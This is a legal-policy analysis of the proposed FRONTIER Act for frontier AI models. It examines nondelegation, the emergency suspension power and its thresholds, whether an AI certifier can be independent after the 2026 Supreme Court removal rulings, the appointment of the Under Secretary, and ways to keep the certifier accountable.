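The aviation statute tells the FAA to set minimum standards in the interest of safety and leaves the details to the agency. FAA rules require catastrophic failures in large airliners to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about an unproven cancer treatment, the Supreme Court explained that a drug is not "safe" under the drug statute if the possible benefit to the patient does not offset the drug's potential to kill or injure.

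The FRONTIER standard is more detailed than "adequate protection" and resembles the test for drugs, but only loosely. The FDA weighs a drug's effects on patients who have a particular disease, and the patients who risk the side effects are mostly those who might benefit. A frontier model has no single use, and the victims of an epidemic it helped cause might never have used it. Congress could lawfully ask an agency to weigh gains to one group against deaths in another, but the agency would have much less experience to guide it than the FDA has with drugs.

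### Two certifiers and one model

Suppose two certifiers assess the model that gives competent help with a pathogen. They agree that, with its safeguards in place, the model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths. At $13 million a life, close to the figure the Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss is $1.3 billion.

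The first certifier estimates that the model will add $5 billion to the economy and passes it. The second asks how much it will add beyond what people could already do with the models on sale, gets $500 million, and fails it. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, and both readings of "anticipated benefits" are reasonable. (A third certifier might refuse to treat a million deaths in one disaster as equivalent to the same number spread over many small accidents, and fail the model even at $5 billion.)

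This could easily happen under the July text, because each applicant for an IVO licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary could then license both.

If the certifiers differed only in their forecasts, they would be exercising ordinary discretion, as the EPA did in choosing an ozone limit. Letting them choose the baseline is closer to letting them make policy, but it is still constitutional under current law, since the Court has never required a statute to produce a single right answer. A developer would have a better argument that the certifier failed to explain its choice. The Under Secretary could also fix the inconsistency by rule, because the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments. But Congress would do better to add a sentence to the statute setting the baseline, because a departmental rule could not save the statute if a court found it too vague.

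### The emergency test

The Secretary of Commerce would apply a different test before suspending a model, without weighing the model's benefits. The test is whether the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is already a chance of future harm, so the risk can be present even if the harm is years away. A model with a small but material chance of contributing to an epidemic three years from now arguably presents that risk today. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend the model that the first certifier passed, and the power would be much wider than the word "emergency" suggests.

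The closest precedent favours the government. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power to ban a drug temporarily when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", although the ban exposed people to prosecution. Wilful violation of a FRONTIER emergency order would also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The drug statute listed factors for the Attorney General to consider, including the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health. The July text has no such list, though it requires the Secretary to write down the facts and reasons behind a final order. A court worried about the breadth of "present" would probably follow the approach of the Benzene case and save the statute by reading the word narrowly.

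### Justice Gorsuch's warning

The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the President may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed, but wrote in a solo concurrence that Congress might not have given such agencies broad authority to write rules and decide cases if it had known that the President would control them. The agencies keep that authority after *Slaughter*, but "the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand". Congress granted the authority by simple majority, but a President can veto an attempt to take it back, and Congress may then need two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch therefore wants the Court to enforce the nondelegation doctrine seriously, along with related limits on agencies.

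Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, suggests a different remedy. If Congress could still protect agency heads from dismissal, as the dissenters believe the Constitution allows, it would not have to choose between presidential control and weak agencies.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's earlier concurrence in *Consumers' Research* leads to nearly the opposite conclusion from Gorsuch's. According to SCOTUSblog, Kavanaugh left open whether the answer would differ for a truly independent agency that makes policy. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* reads Kavanaugh as more worried about delegations to independent agencies than to the President, whom the statute's text still constrains. By that logic, *Slaughter* makes broad delegations safer. Kavanaugh's view matters a great deal because Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito,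 who dissented in *Consumers' Research*, would need two more votes for a majority.

A week before *Slaughter*, the Court also passed up a chance to revisit the doctrine when it declined to hear a Georgia company's challenge to the EPA's trading programme for refrigerants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). The company argued that Congress had let the agency choose freely who could take part in the market, and that the appeals court had read missing guidance into the statute, according to Climate Case Chart's *IGas Holdings Inc. v. EPA*. The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, but it means that fewer than the required four justices voted to hear the case.

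Gorsuch's point about mistaken assumptions has little force against a new AI statute. The Secretary of Commerce has always served at the President's pleasure, so a Congress that votes in 2027 will know who controls the certifier. The veto problem still applies in full, because if a President misused the power to suspend models, Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto and repeal the power. An expiry date would solve this by ending the power unless Congress renewed it. The July text limits each final emergency order to 90 days at a time but puts no expiry date on the power.

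### Who sets the thresholds

The thresholds determine which companies face these judgments. Under the July text, the Under Secretary may raise them by regulation but not lower them. This rule covers the 10^26 computing threshold and the revenue and spending figures for large and very large developers. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the others. The relevant factors include better algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

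The bill contains no explanation for the one-way rule, which probably reflects the sponsors' aim of keeping the burden on a few companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, describing the bill as "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier. Small developers can plan knowing that no official will suddenly bring them within the Act. The rule also slightly reduces the nondelegation risk, since the agency cannot extend its own reach or expose new companies to penalties.

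The Constitution doesn't require that caution. In *Touby* the Court allowed an official to add new drugs to a list that carried criminal penalties, and in *Consumers' Research* it accepted a standard that evolves with technology. A power to lower the thresholds under the bill's existing criteria would very likely be lawful too.

Letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold would also make more sense. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold, yet the Under Secretary, who must consider them, can only raise it. If a new training method produced the imagined model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the model would fall outside the Act. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, because those orders apply only to frontier models, and the government would have to rely on the older statutes until Congress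 amended the definition.

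## Whether the certifier can be independent of the President

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the official who would review those thresholds would work for the Secretary of Commerce, who works for the President. A President may be on very good or very bad terms with the company whose model is awaiting a decision, so some supporters of certification would prefer a certifier that the White House can't pressure.

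In this area of law, an independent agency is one whose statute limits the President's power to remove its leaders for political reasons, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, a law firm's summary. The usual wording allows dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Under that wording, the President can dismiss a commissioner for taking bribes but not for refusing a licence to the President's favourite company. Officials without this protection serve at will, so the President can dismiss them for any reason or none.

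### The rulings of June 29, 2026

For ninety years, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) allowed Congress to protect the heads of many agencies from being fired without cause. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without alleging misconduct. After Humphrey died, his executor pursued the claim for back pay. The government had a strong precedent in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which held that President Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. But the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that *Myers* did not apply because the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress then created many more agencies on the same pattern.

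In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, who needs help to use it and can be responsible for the helpers' work only if free to dismiss them. He also relied on the First Congress, which he read as accepting, in a 1789 debate, that the removal power belonged to the President. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except the observation that a body with no executive power may fall outside the rule that the President can dismiss its members freely.

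Roberts also argued, on practical grounds, that agencies outside the President's control are still subject to politics because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a professor and now one of the dissenters, to support this point. He added that voters should know whom to blame when an agency makes a bad decision.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent answered that no clause of the Constitution gives the President an unlimited power of removal, and that the early record is much more mixed than the majority admitted. Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to build agencies. Her first example of work that should be kept at a distance from party politics was managing nuclear energy, because some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". That reason is also the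 best short argument for an independent AI certifier. Anthropic, for example, would have reason to worry after its dispute with the Pentagon if the same administration decided whether it could release a model.

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, because Trump had not given her notice and a chance to respond. The majority also upheld the governors' protection from removal at will, which the government had not challenged. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks whose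 directors were largely free of presidential control. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities.

### The argument against an independent licensing body

Applied to a certifier, *Slaughter* gives this argument:

1. A certifier that can block a model's release binds private companies.
2. Binding private companies under an Act of Congress is an exercise of executive power.
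3. The President must be able to dismiss at will the people who exercise executive power.

It follows that the President must be able to dismiss the head of such a certifier at will.

A blocking power binds companies by definition, whether it is a licensing power or a power to issue emergency orders. Whether the certifier binds companies is in doubt only when its finding has no legal effect of its own.

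Before June, one could reasonably have argued that certification is not executive power. Deciding whether a model meets a published standard looks a lot like judging, which is how the 1935 Court described the FTC's work. Roberts rejected that approach, writing that an agency carrying out Congress's commands against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The opinion identified three such powers at the FTC: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in the government's name. A licensing body would need the first two, and one of them would probably have been enough for the Court to treat its power as executive.

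Critics can still attack the claim about dismissal, as the dissent did. But lower courts can't overrule *Slaughter*, so lawyers will now argue mainly about its limits. The Court has recognized one exception, for the Federal Reserve, and has not settled how the rule applies to lower-ranking officials.

Slaughter had proposed a more lenient test, under which courts would uphold reasonable limits on removal. Roberts replied that Congress could then take over the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Commerce. The current AI bills put their regulators in Commerce, so his example is a problem for anyone who wants those regulators to be independent.

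The closest existing model for an independent AI licensing body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose statute protects its members from removal without cause. Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and after *Slaughter* the protection seems unlikely to survive a challenge. The commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration has long served at the President's pleasure, so presidential control is compatible with serious certification, although it makes the process easier to distort.

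If Congress protected an AI licensing body's leaders from being fired by the President anyway, the rest of the law would probably survive. The Court usually strikes out the unlawful protection and leaves the agency running. The certifier would then have all the powers Congress planned, but the President could fire its head. Legislators who would grant those powers only to an independent body should say in the statute what happens if a court removes the protection.

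### Bodies that test, investigate or advise

Suppose Congress created a laboratory whose only power was to test every frontier model and publish the results. Its findings would be evaluations, which bind nobody. Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power, and gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples of bodies with congressional charters. Congress could very probably protect the laboratory's director from dismissal.

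But the laboratory would need access to unreleased models, and a law requiring developers to provide it would bind them. Roberts cited a distinction from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) between the power to go to court, which is executive, and powers to investigate and inform, which may simply help Congress legislate. A laboratory that collected information for public reports and left enforcement to the Justice Department would have a good argument under *Buckley*. If the laboratory could fine a company for refusing access, it would be in much the same position as the FTC.

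An AI accident investigator could be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but leaves the Federal Aviation Administration to order them. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI board with only these functions would have a reasonable claim to independence, though a weaker one than the laboratory's, because its work would depend on compulsory investigation. *Slaughter* did not decide whether an investigator inside the executive branch can rely on a distinction drawn for bodies that help Congress.

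The NTSB members' protection from removal by the President is harder to defend because the board also hears appeals from pilots whose certificates the FAA has suspended or revoked, and those decisions determine private people's rights. An AI investigator should therefore not also hear developers' appeals if Congress wants to protect its members from removal.

The case for independence is simplest for an advisory board whose advice nobody has to follow. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) suggested that *Humphrey's Executor* might cover only purely advisory agencies such as the Commission on Civil Rights. *Slaughter* left room for roughly that category, but Roberts also wrote that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on the President. A board that advised Congress on frontier models would comfortably meet that condition. If the Secretary of Commerce had to consult a board whose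 members were protected from removal before every decision, the government could plausibly object that Congress was choosing the President's advisers. No majority of the Supreme Court has ruled on that objection.

### An office that works for Congress

Congress could avoid the problem by putting the testers in a congressional office. *Slaughter* expressly allows it to set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, but such an office can do less than an executive agency.

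Congressional leaders picked four of the six voting members of the original Federal Election Commission. The Court held in *Buckley* that a commission chosen this way could gather information but could not write binding rules, decide who had broken the law or bring enforcement suits, because only officers appointed under Article II can do those things.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) struck down part of a budget law that told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to calculate the spending cuts needed to reduce the deficit. The Comptroller General only wrote a report, but the President had to order the cuts it specified. The Court treated interpreting a statute in order to carry it out as the essence of executing the law, and held that Congress could not give that power to an official it could remove.

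If a second statute required the Secretary of Commerce to block any model the publishing laboratory failed, the laboratory's staff would do the same work as before, but their report would now determine whether a company could sell its product. Making that determination is executive power under *Bowsher*, so under *Slaughter* the President would have to be able to dismiss the laboratory's head. If the statute instead required the Secretary to consider the report and decide separately, the laboratory could probably keep its independence.

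This suggests a workable split in which an independent laboratory tests models for Congress and a removable official decides what to do about the results. Congress already has a roughly similar office, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be directed by the President. A President could ignore the laboratory's findings, but Congress and the public could still read them.

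The Copyright Office is harder to classify as legislative or executive because it is part of the Library of Congress but registers private claims and helps write regulations. When the administration removed its head, Shira Perlmutter, she sued, and the Supreme Court declined to suspend a lower court's order keeping her in office during the case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court said this was not a ruling on the merits. A testing office at the Library of Congress that also issued certificates would raise the same unresolved issue.

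### A specialized court

Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges life tenure. Congress has created other courts whose judges serve fixed terms, such as the Tax Court, which hears taxpayers' disputes with the Internal Revenue Service. *Slaughter* expressly left open whether Congress may protect those judges from dismissal. The government's lawyer had told the Court that these courts raised different questions.

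Congress could create an AI court like the Tax Court to hear appeals from developers whose models the certifier refused to certify. The court would decide only whether the certifier had followed the law, and would not take applications or test models. If Tax Court judges keep their protection from removal, the AI court's judges probably would too.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, spends most of its time deciding cases and is about as court-like as an agency gets. But the D.C. Circuit held that Congress cannot restrict the President's power to remove its members. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal the day after *Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). That refusal set no precedent, but it left the ruling in force. Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* asked why deciding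 cases should be executive power at the FTC and something else at the Tax Court. The majority did not answer, so the label "court" offers less security than it seems to.

An AI court that received applications, ran evaluations and granted permission to release models would be a licensing agency whose officials were called judges, and *Slaughter* would almost certainly apply to it.

### A Federal Reserve for AI

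The most ambitious idea is to model the certifier on the central bank. The comparison has some force, since both jobs are technical and both tempt a government to favor short-term gains. A President facing an election may want low interest rates or an impressive American model released on schedule, and the harm from giving in may appear only later.

Lawyers disagree about what *Cook* means for other agencies. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the majority as placing the Federal Reserve in a class of entities that do not exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service puts more weight on the history and thinks the Court might look for founding-era counterparts to other agencies.

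An AI licensing body fails on both readings. For the reasons already given, it would exercise executive power, and it has no founding-era equivalent. The nearest early equivalent is probably federal steamboat inspection, which Congress did not begin until 1838. Even if a court accepted such a late example, there would have to be evidence that the President could not remove the inspectors.

Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* reports that lawyers have criticized the exception for the Federal Reserve as detached from the Court's own theory of presidential power. The critics have a good point, because the Fed supervises banks and can punish them, which binds private parties as much as anything the FTC does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. A defender of an independent AI body could argue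 that if history justifies exempting one powerful regulator from presidential control, the nature of AI risk should justify exempting another.

That argument would need five votes. The three *Slaughter* dissenters might accept it, but Roberts and Kavanaugh would both have to join them. Kavanaugh's stated reason in *Cook* was that the Federal Reserve's status had long been settled and should stay settled, which wouldn't apply to a new agency.

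Congress might try to avoid this by making the Federal Reserve the certifier. That would be risky, because Roberts described the possible exception as covering the Federal Reserve "to the extent" that it follows the tradition of the early banks, and testing AI models has no connection with that tradition. The most likely result would be a fight over whether the governors' protection from removal extends to their AI duties, which would needlessly put the central bank's independence at risk.

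### Who may appoint the certifier's head

The FRONTIER Act doesn't try to make the certifier independent of the President. Its legal question about personnel is how officials are appointed, which the Constitution also controls.

*Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) sets out the three categories of federal personnel. A principal officer exercises significant authority under federal law and has no supervising officer. The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. An inferior officer also exercises significant authority but works under a principal officer's supervision, and Congress may let the President, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers alone. Everyone else is an employee, to whom the Appointments Clause does not apply.

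Four Supreme Court cases show how much supervision is enough to make someone an inferior officer.

In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Secretary of Transportation had appointed civilian judges to a Coast Guard appeals court without Senate confirmation. The Court held that the judges were inferior officers because Senate-confirmed officials directed and supervised their work at some level. The Coast Guard's chief lawyer could remove them from their assignments without cause, and a higher military court could review their decisions.

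*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) is especially relevant to AI certification because it concerned a body that regulates private auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the board's members and could remove them only for good cause. The Court assumed that the President could also remove the commissioners only for cause, and held five to four that two layers of protection were unconstitutional. It struck out the board members' protection, which allowed the commission to dismiss them at will. The Court then readily concluded that they were inferior officers, whom the commission could lawfully appoint.

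The Secretary of Commerce appoints administrative patent judges, who can cancel patents. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that appointment by the Secretary alone was incompatible with the power to make final decisions that no Senate-confirmed officer could review. The Court fixed the problem by letting the director of the Patent Office, whom the Senate confirms, review the judges' decisions.

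*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel of volunteer medical experts whose high ratings oblige health insurers to cover preventive services without charge. A technical rating thus creates a legal duty for private companies, much as a model evaluation might. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the members. The Supreme Court held six to three that they were inferior officers, because the Secretary could dismiss them at will and could stop a recommendation before it took effect. The statute called for the members to be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure, but Kavanaugh's majority opinion did not read that wording as freeing them from the Secretary's supervision.

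### The Under Secretary for AI Security

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the Under Secretary as a new officer whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. The power to write the Act's rules and license the IVOs is clearly significant authority, so the appointment is valid only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

The under secretary title might suggest otherwise, since the President nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The earlier discussion draft gave most of these duties to the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary also appoints, and the sponsors may have upgraded the title without rethinking the appointment. But the title doesn't settle the matter, because the cases depend on supervision.

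The July text is probably sound on supervision. It gives the Under Secretary no protection from dismissal, and the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove them unless a statute provides otherwise. The Secretary could therefore fire an Under Secretary who issued an unwelcome rule. The Secretary, not the Under Secretary, would also issue emergency orders, the most drastic power in the bill.

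A developer's best counterargument would rest on *Arthrex*. The bill gives the rulemaking and licensing powers to the Under Secretary by name, and if a court read this as excluding the Secretary, no Senate-confirmed officer could reverse the Under Secretary's decisions. A developer could add that an official who writes rules for a whole industry is far more powerful than a patent judge deciding one case. The government would reply that the statute in *Arthrex* expressly kept review within the patent board, and that the Court in *Braidwood* relied on a department head's general authority to supervise. The government would probably win, but the sponsors could remove most of the risk by adding a sentence that lets the Secretary review and reverse any action of the Under Secretary.

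It would be worth adding because an invalid appointment can force an agency to redo its work. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court ordered a new hearing before a different official for an investment adviser whose case had gone to an improperly appointed judge. A company facing a costly corrective-action rule, or an auditor that had lost its licence, would have a strong incentive to raise the same objection.

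The November revision does not appear to have changed the appointment arrangement. *Transformer*'s account describes a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and neither of the main changes it lists concerns the appointment. If a later text provides for presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, the constitutional problem disappears, since that method is lawful for both principal and inferior officers. But confirmation could easily take up much of the 180 days that the July bill allows for writing the main rules.

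### Could Congress protect an inferior officer?

Because *Slaughter* concerned the head of an agency, Congress might try to protect an official one level down. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also limit that officer's removal. Congress could therefore provide that the Secretary may dismiss the Under Secretary only for cause. The Secretary would still serve at will, so the Under Secretary would have one layer of protection rather than the two that the Court rejected in *Free Enterprise Fund*.

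Protection from dismissal makes an official less likely to count as an inferior officer. If the Under Secretary counted as a principal officer, the position would require Senate confirmation and lose that protection under *Slaughter*. To avoid this, Congress would have to let the Secretary reverse the Under Secretary's decisions. The Under Secretary could then refuse to approve a bad rule without fear of dismissal, but the Secretary could approve it anyway.

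The government would also have a strong objection based on *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), where the Court described the exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. If that description is the rule, the Under Secretary's removal protection would fail, because the Under Secretary would make policy for the entire frontier industry.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the treatment of inferior officers among the questions *Slaughter* left open. Bednar thinks the only defensible reading is that the decision covers principal officers, and points out that Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence describes the holding that way. But Roberts wrote mostly about "subordinates", a much broader term, and omitted the reassurance about the civil service that the Court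 had given in earlier cases.

The first ruling on the issue favoured civil service protection. Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, was dismissed in February 2025, and the administration argued that the Constitution allowed this whatever the civil service laws provided. Judge Michael Nachmanoff, of the federal district court in eastern Virginia, disagreed in a decision that Baker and colleagues described in July. He held that *Perkins* survives *Slaughter* and that the restriction on dismissal clearly did not prevent the President from carrying out constitutional duties.

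That reasoning is persuasive because the President can fire the Secretary and the Secretary can overrule the official, so they still control what the government does. But the decision gives an AI Under Secretary only modest help, because it comes from a single trial court and Comans handled budgets rather than writing rules for private companies.

### The people who run the tests

Most of a certifier's staff would be scientists and engineers, and pressure on them could matter more than pressure on the agency's head, because a tester can make a dangerous model look safe by trying fewer prompts. Civil service law normally allows an agency to dismiss these employees only for a cause that promotes the efficiency of the service.

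The constitutional position of the certifier's officials depends on what they have the power to decide. Comans supervised about 450 employees and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion, yet Nachmanoff doubted that she was an officer. Baker and colleagues think she probably was, narrowly, because federal regulations gave her authority over certain disaster costs. They conclude that seniority, staff numbers and budgets will matter less than whether a statute or regulation gives the official authority to make decisions.

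At a certifier, an evaluator who tests whether a model will give dangerous biological help is almost certainly an employee, while a division chief who signs the certificate could be an inferior officer. Two colleagues of the same rank could have different protection from removal if the department's regulations let only one of them sign. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by keeping the testers' job separate from the legal decision to certify.

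The administration's broadest victory so far predates *Slaughter*. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the Attorney General could dismiss two immigration judges despite their statutory protections, because they were inferior officers with important adjudicative and policymaking authority. Two law professors criticized the board's test in *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026), filed in July, arguing that it would strike down civil service protections for thousands of federal employees. On June 17 the Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, ordered new briefs and oral argument in *Jackler v. DOJ* (2026). CBS News reported in August that the court would consider the case in the autumn (*Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*, 2026). A decision for the government would put the job protections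 of any certifier's senior examiners at risk if they made binding decisions.

Even a tester with good legal protection may struggle to enforce it. Most federal employees must first challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the President can now remove at will. Comans avoided the board because the government had relied on the Constitution alone, and the judge held that such a dismissal was not an action under the civil service statute. An agency could prevent this by citing a ground in the statute.

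A different argument, that the board no longer works as Congress intended, has had less success. In May the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court for accepting a version of it that no party had raised. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, added that the argument was also wrong.

The administration is also changing who has protection. Gorsuch's concurrence mentions a 2026 rule that exposes tens of thousands more positions, in both ordinary and formerly independent agencies, to an exception for policy-related jobs. An AI evaluator who helped write testing standards might fall within that exception.

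These rules could affect test results even if nobody is fired. Bednar cites a recent survey in which 22.5 percent of federal employees felt confident they could report a suspected violation of law without retaliation, compared with 72 percent who gave a similar answer in 2024. The two surveys may not be perfectly comparable, and neither concerned AI. But a tester who expects retaliation has a reason to describe an alarming result as inconclusive, and nobody outside the office would know.

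## Keeping a certifier accountable when its head can be fired at will

After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer stop a President from firing the head of a certifier that can block a model's release. It can still make the certifier accountable in other ways, but people who ask for an "accountable" AI regulator often mean different things.

### Accountable to whom?

An agency can answer to elected officials, meaning the President can direct its work. It can answer to law and evidence, meaning its decisions must follow the statute and the test results, and someone can check that they do. Or it can answer to the public, who can judge a decision only if they know who made it and why.

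Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law, and a developer applies for a licence for a model that gives competent help with a pathogen. The staff find that the safeguards don't work and recommend refusal. The President, who is on good terms with the company, tells the Secretary of Commerce to grant the licence, and the Secretary signs. The certifier was accountable in the sense that an elected official made the decision. But if the statute allows a licence only for a model with adequate safeguards, the decision is unlawful, and the public won't hear about the staff's finding unless somebody discloses it.

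Overruling the staff isn't always an abuse. The staff might estimate a one in 10,000 chance that a model will contribute to an epidemic, and recommend refusing certification because they think that risk is too high. But how much risk a country should accept in return for new medicines is a political question, and test engineers have no special authority to answer it. If the statute leaves that judgement open, a President who accepts the risk is doing roughly what voters elect presidents to do. Making the staff write "one in a million" instead would be falsifying their estimate. A good statute would therefore have the staff record their estimate of the risk and the Secretary sign the decision on whether to accept it.

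A certifier can publish its general method and its threshold for failure, but it has to keep some of its test questions secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, and a detailed biology test could help someone build a weapon.

### Presidential control as accountability

The Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* reasoned that the power to fire officials keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", in the words of the ruling's official summary. Chief Justice Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a divided executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

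Accountability is a serious argument for letting the President fire a certifier's head at will. If an independent board approved a model that helped start an epidemic, voters could not remove the board, and its members could blame each other. A board might also come to favor the few companies it deals with every week, or block useful models because nobody punishes it for delay. The President could fire a single head in any of these cases.

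But voters judge a President on everything at once, and a second-term President can't run again. The argument also assumes that voters know what the President did. If the President gives the order in a private phone call and the Secretary announces that the model met the standard, voters will blame the Secretary or the testers. So even Roberts's theory supports making presidential instructions public. Disclosure rules are also much safer in court than rules that bar such instructions, because they leave the President with the control that *Slaughter* recognized.

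### Written reasons and reports to Congress

The July FRONTIER text, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Secretary to apply any relevant test methods that the Secretary has published, and attach the results, before making the finding behind a final emergency order. That would make it harder to suspend a critic's model on a pretext. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid the testing requirement by publishing none. A provisional order, which could last 45 days, would need no technical assessment.

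The bill leaves a bigger gap when the Secretary does nothing. If an IVO refers the imagined model as an imminent catastrophic risk and the President tells the Secretary not to act, the bill doesn't require the Secretary to answer the IVO, record a reason or tell Congress. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive referrals might learn of the risk, but they can't issue emergency orders. Congress could require a written answer to every referral within a couple of weeks. It could also require the Secretary to attach the Under Secretary's advice, since the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but is free to disagree.

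When the Secretary issues an order, four congressional committees must receive it within three days, and they get a report on the use of the power every six months. The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, is not one of the four, though it might be the most interested. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's expected leader in the next Congress, plans close oversight of the administration's science cuts. A committee can hold hearings, subpoena documents and threaten to cut the department's budget. It can't cancel the decision, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can override an agency only by passing a law.

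### Phone calls from the White House

Since 1998 it has been a crime for the President, the Vice President, their staff or most cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An employee who gets such a request must report it to an inspector general. Congress could adopt the same rules for AI evaluations.

The government would probably object that Congress can't punish a President for supervising a subordinate, and *Slaughter* strengthens that objection. Supporters of the rule could quote *Myers*, the 1926 decision that *Slaughter* relied on. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote there that the President can't properly influence the result when an official decides an individual case after a hearing, but could still fire the official for the decision afterwards.

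Two appeals courts have drawn a similar line. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit accepted private White House meetings about a rule on power plant pollution, but suggested that conversations about the outcome of an individual case might be different. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a dispute about logging in spotted owl habitat, the Ninth Circuit held that the APA's ban on private contacts during formal hearings covers the President and White House staff. That ban applies only when a statute calls for a decision "on the record" after a hearing. The July FRONTIER text gives a suspended developer a hearing without using those words, so the ban probably wouldn't apply.

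The safest contact rule would leave the President free to instruct the Secretary, bar everyone at the White House from discussing an unfinished evaluation with the testers, and require the Secretary to file a written note of any instruction about a named model. The government might still claim that the note was confidential advice. Contact rules also don't help if the testers already know what the President wants.

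### White House review of rules

Presidents also influence agencies through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that has reviewed agency rules since 1981. Under President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, an agency must send OIRA each significant rule before proposing it and again before making it final. A rule is significant if its annual economic effect is at least $100 million or if it raises novel legal or policy issues, so almost any important rule on frontier models would qualify. OIRA can send a rule back, and agencies rarely publish one over its objection.

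Clinton's order exempted independent agencies from this review. President Trump ended most of that exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which makes agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission submit their significant rules too. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. It also lets the budget director adjust the timing and use of independent agencies' funds, and bars executive branch employees from adopting an official legal position that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's.

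The FRONTIER Under Secretary would work in an ordinary department, so OIRA would review the Act's rules even without the 2025 order. Each review can take up to 90 days, so full-length reviews of the proposal and the final rule would use up the 180 days the bill allows for writing the main rules. The Attorney General could also decide what "anticipated benefits" means for every federal official who applies the Act, which would at least keep certifiers from using different baselines.

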